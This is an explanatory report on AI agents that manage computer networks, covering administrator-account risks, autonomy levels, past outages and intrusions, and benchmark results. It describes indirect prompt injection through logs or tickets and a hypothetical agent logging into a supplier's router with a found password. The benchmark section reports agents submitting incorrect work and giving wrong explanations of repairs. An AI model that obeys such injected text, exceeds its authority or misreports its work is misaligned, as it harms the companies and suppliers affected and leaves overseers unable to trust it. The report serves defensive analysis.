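# AI agents that manage computer networks: risks of intrusion, data theft and outage, and the security measures that limit them

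## What a network-management agent is and what its access allows

A network-management agent is an AI system that plans over several steps and uses tools to monitor, diagnose or change a computer network. It usually relies on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The tools turn the model's text into queries and commands. The agent needs an account on the network's equipment, often the same kind a human administrator holds, and most of the danger comes from that account. Anyone who controls the account can disconnect an office, copy data passing through the network or open a path into somebody else's network.

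Companies have begun to give agents such accounts in ordinary operation. But most publicly reported incidents with AI agents involve agents that write software or agents undergoing security tests, so many claims about network agents are inferred from related cases.

### How a network is run

A computer network moves data in small units called packets. Switches connect the machines within a site. Routers join networks to each other and forward each packet towards its destination, and firewalls admit or block traffic according to a list of rules. Name servers translate names, such as web addresses, into the numerical addresses that machines use; when they fail, most applications stop working even if the physical connections are intact. In larger networks, a central program called a controller stores the intended settings and sends them to many devices at once.

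Engineers divide a network's functions into three planes. The data plane carries users' packets, such as those of an email crossing the office. In the control plane, devices exchange information about which destinations they can reach and use it to work out paths, as when a router finds a new path after a cable breaks. The management plane consists of the interfaces and accounts through which people and programs configure the devices. An administrator who logs in to change a firewall rule uses the management plane, and so does a network-management agent.

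In practice, the planes are not fully separate. In many networks, the administrator's session travels over the same cables as other traffic, so a bad routing change can cut off the person who has to undo it. Careful operators therefore keep out-of-band access, a separate route to the devices that still works when the main network fails.

Configuring a network is also difficult. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) compares how Juniper and Cisco devices handle one task, steering traffic over some links and away from others. On Juniper devices the operator names groups of links and writes "include" or "exclude", while on Cisco devices the operator sets a pattern of bits and a mask. When an instruction includes several groups, Juniper's version accepts a link in any of them but Cisco's requires the link to be in all of them, so a translation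 that looks faithful can change which links are accepted. Lin and colleagues also count more than 150 adjustable settings on a simple switch and over 1,000 in a network of eight. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents for network and IT operations, points out that even when the final configuration is correct, the network may pass through an unsafe state if its devices receive their updates in the wrong order.

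### One repair, step by step

Suppose a company has 200 network devices at three sites: a head office, a factory and a warehouse. A supplier maintains the factory's machines through a remote connection to the factory network. One agent manages all 200 devices and has an administrator account on every device, the controller and the name servers. If each device had as many settings as the simple switch above, the agent would have more than 30,000 settings to keep correct.

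When 20 wireless access points in a warehouse restart together, the monitoring system raises 20 alerts. The agent compares the restart times with a map of the network, finds that all 20 access points connect to the same switch, and treats the alerts as a single fault. This example fault comes from *From Signal to Action*, Cisco's description of its own agents.

Next it queries the telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request traces that systems record. It might request the switch's log, its power readings and a list of recent changes. Bilal and colleagues recommend a few queries that can distinguish between competing explanations. They also want the system to keep every query with its result as an "evidence trace" that a reviewer can inspect.

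A plausible-sounding mistake does the most damage in the next step, diagnosis. Cisco gives the example of an agent that diagnoses a wiring loop and recommends shutting down a port, although the network has no loop. Cisco recommends testing the diagnosis against observable facts, such as the state of the ports. It gives no error rate with the example.

Suppose the agent correctly concludes that last night's change to the switch caused the restarts, and drafts a new change to restore the earlier settings. In the design that Bilal and colleagues propose, a human reviewer then receives a file, which a conversation with the agent cannot replace. The file contains the exact change, its preconditions, the checks already completed, a plan for applying the change to a small part of the network first, the conditions for reversing it, and pointers to the evidence.

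Before execution, the change must pass a gate, which the survey writes as a function g(a, E, Π, I) that returns allow or deny. The input a is the proposed action, E is the evidence trace, Π is the organisation's policy, and I is the set of invariants, properties that must hold before and after every change, such as "guests cannot reach the payment servers". The gate must be outside the agent so that the agent cannot bypass it. A sound gate ensures only that the properties someone has specified hold in the model of the network it checks. Stale evidence, a fault in the checker or a device that misapplies the command can still cause harm.

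After execution the agent checks the result. Cisco's agents run artificial test traffic to see whether users' service has recovered, since equipment can report a healthy status while users still have no connection. If the fault persists, the agent reverses the change, tries again or calls a person. This stage needs hard limits. Bilal and colleagues set budgets for the number of tool calls, the amount of text, the elapsed time and the estimated probability of a harmful change, and note that an agent can repeat the same plan forever without a counter that keeps advancing.

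### Levels of autonomy

An agent's autonomy level is how much of that sequence it may perform without a person. Bilal and colleagues describe four levels and define each by permissions and duties, regardless of which model the agent uses.

| Level | Read tools | Write tools | Mandatory checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only copilot | Search, retrieval, summaries, suggested queries | None | Removal of sensitive data, citation of sources, limits on the rate of queries |
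| Analyst | The same, plus telemetry queries, dependency models and tools that correlate events | None without supervision | Citation of tool results, rules for stopping, escalation to a person |
| Planner-executor | All of the above | Drafts changes; applies them only through approved, limited functions | Policy and invariant checks before execution, minimal permissions, staged rollout, a rollback plan |
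| Closed-loop controller | Continuous monitoring | Applies changes on its own within a narrow set of actions | Strict limits on those actions, automatic rollback, continuous monitors, periodic audits |

The third level covers both drafting changes and applying them, which are quite different permissions. A company can let an agent draft changes but allow only its staff to apply them. The risk also differs in kind at this level, because a planner-executor's mistakes can reach the network, while a copilot's mostly waste time or mislead an engineer.

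Research lags behind the recommendations in the table. Bilal and colleagues surveyed literature up to 28 August 2026 and found 13 operational systems that had been evaluated, across networks and cloud services combined. One was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors. None showed broad closed-loop control with independent checks. Four of the five planner-executors made limited changes, mostly in test environments, but no study tested the whole chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies deploy some systems without describing them publicly, so the count is probably a poor guide to how many are in use.

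### How far operators have gone

Telecom operators rate the automation of their networks on a scale from TM Forum, an industry association, that runs from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (fully autonomous). The scale applies whether or not a language model is involved, so its levels do not correspond to the four above. At level 4, a system acts on its own to carry out a human's stated intention.

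Telefónica had 12 level 4 uses in operation at the end of 2025, including one that automatically adds network capacity in Brazil, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). Each use covers a single task. For its networks as a whole, the company aims for an average level of 3.75 by 2028, and TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking* (2026) gives 2030 as the date for level 4 in Spain, Brazil and Germany. The rest of the industry seems to be at lower levels. Nvidia's *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI* puts typical network automation at levels 2 to 3. In a late-2025 Nvidia survey, 88% of organisations placed themselves between levels 1 and 3, according to Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence drives autonomous networks, customer service gains*, but only about a quarter of respondents were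 operators.

Few operators can document that their systems are safe. In a TM Forum (2026) survey of AI decision-makers at 130 operators, 72% considered their AI trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the association was urging operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions. According to InfoCom's *NGMN* (2026), the NGMN Alliance of mobile operators and their suppliers also considers governance, security and human intervention necessary for wide use, and expects isolated trials to move into operation only gradually. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still describes the use of agents in optical networks, the fibre systems that carry long-distance traffic, as exploratory, although agents in field trials have set up services and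 recovered from failures within minutes.

Ordinary companies report much faster adoption, though the figures come from a survey by Cisco, a network equipment manufacturer, and the research firm Omdia. They questioned 1,000 managers of IT and network operations. *80% of network pros are OK with giving AI an autonomous role* (Desmond, 2026) reports that 51% already use agents that take corrective action in production. It also reports that 56% would give AI a large role only if a human approved its actions, while 24% would do so without human oversight. According to Infobae's *El 84% de las empresas esperan gestionar sus redes con agentes* (2026), companies already let agents act without prior approval to reroute traffic, adjust wireless settings, isolate suspicious devices and resolve incidents from start to finish.

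These figures need some caution, partly because Cisco sells the agents in question. Its preview of the research, *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), gives the number of respondents as 1,396 and describes the 51% once as a share of organisations that use AI and once as a share of all organisations. If the 51% covers only organisations that use AI, which make up three-quarters of the sample, the share of all companies would be nearer 38%. The survey also does not specify how much each agent may change, so it would count both an agent that adjusts the radio strength of an access point and one that rewrites firewall rules.

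In February 2026, Cisco's agents diagnosed faults independently and acted after confirmation (Söldner and Brinkmann, 2026, *Cisco expands AgenticOps with AI for network and security*). Later that year, Cisco described agents that carry out pre-approved types of action alone and queue riskier ones for approval. It also described a simulated copy of the network for testing changes such as new security policies. Finer controls, by type of action, part of the network and time of day, were still to come.

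### What the administrator account makes possible

The agent at the 200-device company can do harm inside the company using only the ordinary functions of the equipment.

The agent can copy traffic. Most business switches have a mirroring function, meant for troubleshooting, that copies everything passing through one port to another, and some can send the copy to a distant address. Encryption protects the content of most web traffic, but factory machines and older file transfers often send data unencrypted, and even encrypted traffic shows who communicates with whom. The agent could also use the name servers to send staff to a fake payroll system.

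A network-management agent can open the firewall. A single added rule might let the guest wireless network reach the payment servers. Because such a rule interrupts nothing, it triggers no outage alarm and could stay in place for months.

The agent can read stored credentials. Device configurations often contain the keys for encrypted connections, passwords for monitoring systems and the secrets that devices share with the login server, sometimes in a form that is easy to reverse. The controller and its backups hold these credentials for all three sites. Even a read-only agent, if it can see full configuration files, can leak keys that give someone else write access. Those keys keep working until someone replaces them, even if the company closes the agent's account.

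The agent can also cut off the warehouse by disabling one port on its main router or deleting the route to it. If the agent reaches that router only through the link it has just disabled, it cannot reverse the command, and without out-of-band access an engineer has to drive there. A faulty template that the controller sends to every device would take down all three sites. This account's blast radius, the set of systems that one wrong or malicious action can affect, is the whole company.

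The agent's access can also put the supplier at risk. The supplier connects to the factory through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel between two networks across the internet. The agent controls the company's end and could let any machine in the factory send traffic through it. The supplier can limit the risk by setting its firewall to accept only replies from the machines it maintains. If the firewall trusts the entire factory network, the supplier's own computers are exposed to attack.

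Shared credentials could let the agent reach other customers without a tunnel. If the supplier's technicians use the same password for every customer, and one of them left it in a router's configuration at the factory, the agent can read it there. It may then be able to log in to other customers' equipment wherever the login page is reachable from the internet. Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for moving from one compromised machine or account to others.

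An agent's access is widest when a service provider uses it to manage many customers' networks. Suppose the company stops running its own network and hires a provider that manages 80 similar customers with one controller and one agent. The agent's account now covers 16,000 devices at 80 organisations. Moving from one customer's network to another requires no break-in, because the provider already does this every day as part of its normal work.

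### Four causes of harm

The same harmful command can have very different origins. Return to the rule that lets guests reach the payment servers.

The agent may add an overly permissive firewall rule by mistake. For example, when shop staff report failed card payments, it might wrongly blame the firewall and add a rule that admits far more traffic than the payment terminals need.

An outsider may manipulate the agent through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads. The attacker has no account on the network but gets a sentence into a log or support ticket, and the agent treats it as an instruction.

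Someone in charge of the agent may misuse it deliberately. For example, an administrator who plans to steal card data could order the agent to open a network path to the data. Greater accuracy would make this case worse, because the agent would carry out the order more reliably.

The remaining cause is intrusion that the agent undertakes without being ordered to or deceived by an attacker. For example, a manager might tell the agent to restore a failed data feed from the supplier. If the fault is in the supplier's router, the agent might log in there with a password it found in a configuration file and change the setting. The agent would then have exceeded its authority while pursuing a legitimate task.

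All four causes can appear in the device's own log as a valid command from a valid account. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the instructions people gave the agent and the material it read before it acted. The causes also call for different defences. Better diagnosis reduces error but does little against a dishonest administrator. A gate that blocks any path from guests to the payment servers works whatever the cause, unless the person misusing the agent can also rewrite the gate.

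The hardest distinction to draw is between an error and an intrusion that nobody asked the agent to carry out. An agent that logs in to the supplier's router has made an error if the company's inventory wrongly lists the router as the company's own, but has intruded if the inventory marks it as the supplier's. Without a record of what the agent had read before logging in, an investigator may be unable to tell which happened.

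## Past failures: outages and intrusions through management systems without AI agents

People and conventional software caused large outages and intrusions through management access long before anyone gave that access to an AI agent. The cases below are good evidence of how far harm can spread from one account or management product, because a router executes a valid command the same way whoever sends it. They can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to send a harmful command. Nobody has shown publicly that an AI agent took part in any of them. Even for human engineers, a list of disasters gives no failure rate, because it leaves out the routine commands that worked.

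### Meta's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command disconnected all the data centres of Facebook (now Meta). The company published an explanation the next day (Facebook, 2021).

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private network, the backbone, made of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Engineers regularly take parts of it offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. During one of these jobs, someone issued a command that was meant to assess the backbone's available capacity but took down all its connections. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked this one, but a bug in the tool let it through.

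In *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a conference talk from Meta, Richard (2022) said the outage lasted about six hours and attributed it to configuration changes that the maintenance commands made. A command intended to measure the network had therefore changed it. A company could make the same mistake if it sorts an agent's tools into "read" and "write" by their intended purpose. Meta never published the command, the audit tool's name or the nature of the bug, and a spokesman had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about the tool. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tool checked for the wrong thing or failed to complete its check.

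The loss of the backbone then caused a second failure. Facebook's name servers are in smaller facilities at the edge of its network. They announce their addresses to the rest of the internet through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to share information about which addresses they can reach. If a name server loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, because lost contact normally means that its own connection is faulty. This rule makes sense when one location fails, but on 4 October every location lost contact at once, and all the name servers withdrew their announcements. They were still running, but computers elsewhere on the internet could not reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

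Engineers could not reach the routers remotely because the normal route ran through the failed network and the out-of-band access was also down. Many of the internal tools for investigating outages depended on the name servers. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed their entry, and the routers are difficult to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considered these protections worth the slower recovery because they keep intruders out day to day.

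Once the backbone was working, the engineers raised the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. The engineers drew on drills in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, although no drill had simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

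An agent with the same account could have caused the same outage. The audit tool was the kind of gate that Bilal and colleagues recommend, but it failed. An agent running in one of those data centres would also have lost contact with the routers.

### SolarWinds Orion

Attackers who take over the product that manages a network can gain an administrator's access without stealing an administrator's password. SolarWinds Orion is a set of programs for monitoring networks and managing device configurations. According to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges" so that it could monitor all the different systems it managed.

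The attackers inserted a malicious version of one Orion file into SolarWinds' software production process. The file then received the company's genuine digital signature, which customers' systems use to check that software comes from its maker. Once installed, the file contacted an internet address specific to that customer, in traffic that imitated Orion's normal communications. The attackers could then direct the file at selected victims to a second server, from which they sent commands. They did not follow up at every organisation that had installed the file, so the number of infected networks overstates the number they exploited.

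At some of the organisations they pursued, the attackers moved from the network to its users' email. They gained high privileges in the directory that holds an organisation's user accounts and took the certificate used to sign login tokens, which services accept as proof that a user has logged in. With the certificate, the attackers could make valid tokens and present them to hosted email and other services. CISA saw the attackers target the mailboxes of IT staff and the people responding to the incident.

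Because the tokens were valid, defenders had no failed logins or obvious malware to notice. CISA advised them to look for actions outside a user's normal duties, such as a personnel department's account opening a security intelligence database. This check works poorly for accounts like Orion's or a network-management agent's, which normally log in to most of the network.

CISA's cleanup instructions give a useful measure of blast radius. CISA defined a network as all the machines that share a trust relationship or any account credentials with Orion. If the company with 200 devices applied this definition to its agent, the network would include all three sites, and also the supplier if a factory router held the supplier's password. Organisations had to change every credential Orion had used before rebuilding it. Where the attackers had gone further, CISA told organisations to assume that the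 whole environment was compromised and warned that they might have to rebuild it.

The activity had begun by March 2020, and on 13 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. CISA also found cases in which the intruders had guessed passwords or used poorly protected administrator credentials, and some victims did not use Orion at all. The damage from the whole campaign therefore cannot all be attributed to Orion.

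### Salt Typhoon

The intrusions known as Salt Typhoon show what attackers gain from the routers themselves. The main public account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued with agencies from 12 other countries. It describes attacks since at least 2021 on telecom, government, transport, hotel and military networks, and links them to Chinese companies that supply China's intelligence services. "Salt Typhoon" is one security-industry name for a group whose activity partly overlaps with these attacks.

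The attackers mostly got in through publicly known flaws, one of them catalogued in 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. They also broke into routers whose owners did not interest them, because they could use those routers to reach other networks. From there they moved through trusted links between providers, or between a provider and its customers. The factory's supplier in the earlier example faces the same danger on a smaller scale than these national telecom networks.

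They then used mostly standard router functions. They turned on traffic mirroring and packet capture, which records passing traffic in a file, and collected the traffic of particular customers of internet providers. They added their own addresses to the lists of permitted traffic, created accounts, and built tunnels to carry data out. They sometimes changed routes so that traffic passed through equipment they controlled.

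The agencies list the commands used in one theft of credentials. Many operators have a central login server for their network equipment, and routers communicate with it through a protocol called TACACS+. The attackers set a router to record only traffic on the TACACS+ port, saved the recording on the router, and prepared to copy it to an outside server. TACACS+ encrypts its messages with a secret shared by the router and the login server. In at least one case, the router's configuration file stored this secret in an easily reversed encoding. Anyone with both the file and the recording could decrypt administrators' logins and use them on other devices. Defenders stopped the intruders before they went further on that network, so the agencies infer the attackers' purpose from the commands.

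When the attackers found credentials belonging to automation tools, they used them to list and enter other devices. The agencies give the example of RANCID, a program that logs in to routers and archives their configurations. A network-management agent's credentials would be at least as useful to attackers, because the agent has to log in to the same devices and may also have permission to change them.

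The attackers also made themselves hard to find by clearing logs or turning logging off, and some of their tunnels made their actions appear to come from inside the network. They used the victims' monitoring tools to watch for configuration changes, and sometimes compromised mail servers or administrators' accounts to learn whether anyone had noticed them. The agencies therefore warn that removing only part of the attackers' access may alert them, and advise defenders to try to find all of it before removing any.

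The agencies do not know how the attackers first got into many of these networks, and they call this a critical gap. Once inside, the attackers had to learn each network from its configuration files, diagrams and inventories. A network-management agent usually starts with that material and a working account, so anyone who takes control of it can skip much of this work.

### The outages of November 2026

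In November 2026, politicians and the public asked whether AI agents were already disrupting networks after several large failures within a week. The organisations involved have attributed the failures to more ordinary causes.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed worldwide on 12 November and was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). In Britain, the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services, and some operations did not go ahead. The cause was a defective fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July on its gateway servers, which stand between users and services such as email. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that, under certain loads, many tasks queued for one shared resource and the server stopped responding. Microsoft's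 load tests had concentrated on weaker machines, where the problem was less severe.

ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes a statement by Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, who said the company had rolled out the fix over several weeks through its safe-deployment process and that it then ran for more than three months without trouble. A gradual rollout should expose a bad change while few machines have it, but this one did not because the load that triggered the defect did not arise until November.

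Two routine events then combined. About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams moved onto the gateway that also served email, while almost 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason. When servers began to fail at the busiest time of the American day, the traffic management system sent their users to servers that still worked, and those failed too. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours.

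Sending users away from a failed server is the right response to a single failure, as was withdrawing one faulty name server at Facebook. In both cases, simple automation repeated the action until the service was down. An agent that reroutes traffic could do the same if it checks only whether the users it just moved are back online.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed each server as it returned, and because Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install a fix, restart it again and reconnect it, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The barriers that normally confine a fault to one part of the gateway had also failed. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm*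 (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and a partitioned gateway.

On 13 November, work on a router at one remote site led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. Its contractor, L3Harris, was replacing an old copper line with fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. Bedford said a technician had tried to install the router in October and failed. When the technician came back, he did not know that a fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of signalling spread from the backup copper line across the network.

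The flood was about 1,000 attempts to connect every four to five seconds. It destabilised older equipment and affected 17 of the 22 regional control centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* gives these figures and reports about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, not all of them because of the stop. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said L3Harris had done the same kind of work on the FAA's network thousands of times without such a result. This suggests that such failures are rare, but nobody has published a count.

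Work at one site affected most of the country's air traffic control, and the companies involved dispute the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router's manufacturer, said the device "functioned as it was configured to by the installer", according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), which adds that Duffy asked for an independent investigation on 2 December.

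**JPMorgan Chase and the NSA.** Much less is public about the other two failures. JPMorgan Chase attributed delayed transactions on 16 November to a software bug that affected its internal hardware systems, and gave no further comment to the Associated Press, whose report KSL published. On 17 November, the NSA's internal network for classified information went down. The network has no connection to the public internet, but this did not protect it from a failure during maintenance. The agency's statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said staff had been installing security patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and some systems had not restarted as expected.

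### The dispute over AI's part

Officials and companies almost immediately denied that a cyberattack was the cause. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, objected in the Los Angeles Times that organisations still unsure of the cause could not rule out an attack. His objection was reasonable at the time, but Microsoft and the FAA have since published explanations detailed enough to account for the failures without an attack, though the FAA's is still preliminary. Only short statements are publicly available for JPMorgan and the NSA.

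The available counts suggest that the week's outages were unusually visible but not much more numerous than usual. Rob Karas, an official at CISA, said his team had compared the week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit" (MeriTalk, 2026). *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) gives figures from Downdetector, a website where people report service failures. The site received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year, but the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, against a typical five. The two figures are compatible, since one failure at Microsoft can generate more complaints than many small ones. Some observers thought that so many failures in one week could not be a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called that "statistically improbable"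 and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI, but these counts do not support him.

A more plausible theory is that AI contributed to the outages indirectly. AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months, and administrators have to patch them quickly, before attackers can exploit them. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports the argument that having less time to prepare each patch makes human error more likely. Clayton applied this argument to the outages generally, and Senator Mark Warner has made a similar argument.

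Of the four outages, the NSA's supports the theory most directly, because Clayton named the PHP patches and AI had helped find the flaws they correct. The FAA's outage fits badly, because the contractor was replacing a copper line that was due to be discontinued. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but the fix had been running since the summer, and the company has not disclosed what it was for. JPMorgan has not said where its bug came from.

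Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that write and change code might be contributing. According to Walker, this could happen if AI speeds up software writing so much that overloaded reviewers miss mistakes. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubts that this explains the November failures, which she considers cascades of a kind engineers have known for decades. Neither explanation requires an agent with access to a network's management plane.

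As of early December 2026, no public evidence ties any of these outages to an AI agent. Microsoft's final report rules out the use of AI tools as a cause, and Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, played no role. Both statements come from the organisations involved, and outsiders have not examined the logs that could confirm them. In the FAA case, Duffy accused L3Harris of withholding network logs, while the company replied that officials had been able to see them at its headquarters since 14 November.

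## Benchmark tests: how often agents configure and repair networks correctly

Benchmarks can measure how often agents fail, which a list of past outages cannot. Researchers give agents hundreds of tasks on imitation networks, where mistakes don't interrupt anyone's service, and count how many they complete. Three studies test agents this way on writing or changing network configurations. Success rates range from under 5% to 85%, depending on the model and the task. Only one of the three clearly reports how often an agent's repair breaks something that worked before.

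### Success rates on imitation networks

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents built on two 2024 language models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. In the planning tasks, the agent wrote code to query or change a model of a data centre with 5,493 parts, for example to add a switch. In the routing tasks, the agent had to restore contact between all the machines in a small network with one router, after the researchers introduced one or two faults. The policy tasks used a demonstration online shop made of 11 small programs running on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The researchers had altered the rules on which of these programs may contact each other. An agent succeeded if the network ended in the intended state. Average success was 24%, and the best agent stayed below 60%.

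*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an administrator's daily work. It ran manufacturers' router software in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, so the agents had to use the commands of real routers. The researchers built 96 task templates from manuals, tutorials and practice exercises, then filled in each one with five sets of names, addresses and other values to make 480 tasks. In each of its 20 turns, an agent could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait or submit its work. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, and an agent passed a task only if every test succeeded.

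DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 85.2% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a company to run itself, passed 4.6%. Letting a model reason at length before each action raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate from 23.3% to 42.1% but lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's to 73.8%. Part of that drop came from runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote several actions in one turn, received an error message because the rules allow only one, and submitted without having changed anything.

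Some agents also submitted incorrect work. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 3.3% of runs without extended reasoning, and Qwen3-8B in 46% of runs with it. In a company, such a submission would probably close the ticket and leave the fault for users to discover.

The third study, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), used much larger networks, with up to 754 devices and 200,000 lines of configuration. Its 231 broken configurations come from a dataset generated for *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026). Each contains several faults, such as a wrong address range on a link or a rule that denies traffic it should permit. The faults change less than 1% of the lines on average, but in the worst case they break almost half of the properties the network should have. The test uses a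 program called Batfish to calculate where traffic would go based on the configuration files, without running any routers.

Protogeros and colleagues asked nine models to repair each network in a single answer, and the best model repaired 25% of them completely. Asadli and colleagues then let four models (GPT-5 mini, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B) read and edit files in up to 30 steps. All four did better this way than with a single answer.

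### A wrong configuration that every router accepted

Liu and colleagues describe their failed runs only briefly. They do print one full run that went badly wrong before the agent recovered, and it shows how valid commands can produce the wrong network.

Four routers form a ring. Core connects to Aria and Brick, and both of those connect to Eason. Core holds three groups of addresses, which the agent labelled P1, P2 and P3. The task set a goal for each:

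- All traffic to P1 must enter Core over the link from Brick.
- Brick's traffic to P2 must go the long way round, through Eason and Aria.
- Eason must be unable to reach P3, while Aria and Brick can.

The routers use the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), in which each router sends its neighbours the number of steps to each destination. The neighbours choose the shortest route, and a distance of 16 means "unreachable". An administrator can steer traffic with an offset list, which adds a number to the distance for chosen addresses so that a route looks longer than it is.

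The agent read all four configurations and made Core announce the three groups. It then tried to add an offset for P1, but Core rejected the command because it was entered in the wrong mode. On the next turn, Core accepted `offset-list P1 out 5 Ethernet0/0`, which adds 5 to the distance that Core announces to Aria. The agent used a similar command on Brick for P2.

For P3, the agent entered `offset-list P3 out 16 Ethernet0/0` on Core, which again accepted the command without a warning. The agent waited 30 seconds for the routers to exchange their new distances, then checked their routes. The routes for P2 were correct, but Aria was still sending P1 traffic straight to Core. The result for P3 was partly the reverse of the goal, because Aria had lost its route while Eason still had one through Brick.

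The agent had made two mistakes with one command. It had blocked the announcement of P3 towards Aria, although Eason could also learn the route from Brick. It had also replaced its earlier P1 list with the P3 list, because Core keeps only one offset list of this kind for each interface and direction. The agent noticed the second mistake when it reread Core's configuration and the P1 line was missing. Core had accepted the command because it was valid, and a router has no record of what the administrator wants the whole network to do.

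The agent then restored P1 on Core and moved the P3 rule to Eason, where it covered announcements from both neighbours. Test messages to P3 got through from Aria and Brick but not from Eason. The agent submitted on turn 19 of 20 and passed. If it had submitted right after the P3 command, it would have failed, even though every line of its configuration was valid.

In a task to join separate sites into one network, an agent replaced the link addresses in its instructions with its own numbering scheme. The configuration was reasonable in itself, but it didn't match the network in the task.

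### Repairs that break something else

An agent that fails to fix a fault leaves the company with the problem it already had, whereas a harmful repair adds a new one. Asadli and colleagues measure these outcomes separately. They list properties that the correct network has, such as "router A can reach these addresses" or "traffic from router B cannot reach them". After the repair, they count the broken properties that the agent restored (F), the broken ones it left unrepaired (U), and the working ones it broke (R):

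fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose a fault breaks 40 properties. If the agent restores 30 of them, leaves 10 broken and breaks 10 others, the fix score is 60% and the regression rate is 20%.

The most detailed results are for GPT-5 mini. In some runs, the model could call a verifier that checked the edited configuration and listed the properties that still failed.

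| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 33.9% | 13.3% | $0.018 |
| Up to 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% | $0.091 |
| Up to 10 steps, with verifier | 28.5% | 2.0% | $0.023 |
| Up to 20 steps, with verifier | 42.7% | 0.9% | $0.050 |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% | $0.049 |

Working in steps cut the damage by about two-thirds, and the verifier removed most of the rest. The verifier also lowered the fix score at 30 steps, perhaps because the model edited more cautiously. Weaker models benefited even more from working in steps, which reduced regression rates among the open models from as high as 34.2% with a single answer to below 6%.

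These are the best available figures for harmful network repairs, but they are easy to misread. A regression rate of 1.3% could come from slight damage in many networks or severe damage in a few, so it does not show what share of repairs did damage. The rate also gives every property the same weight, so losing a backup path counts as much as letting guests reach the payment servers. The verifier checked exactly the properties that determined the final score, but most companies lack a complete list of what their network should and should not allow, so they should expect worse results from the same tool.

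The written explanations did not improve along with the repairs. Agents that worked in steps blamed more things that were not faulty than the same models did when they gave a single answer. A person reviewing a change for approval may therefore read a wrong explanation of a good repair.

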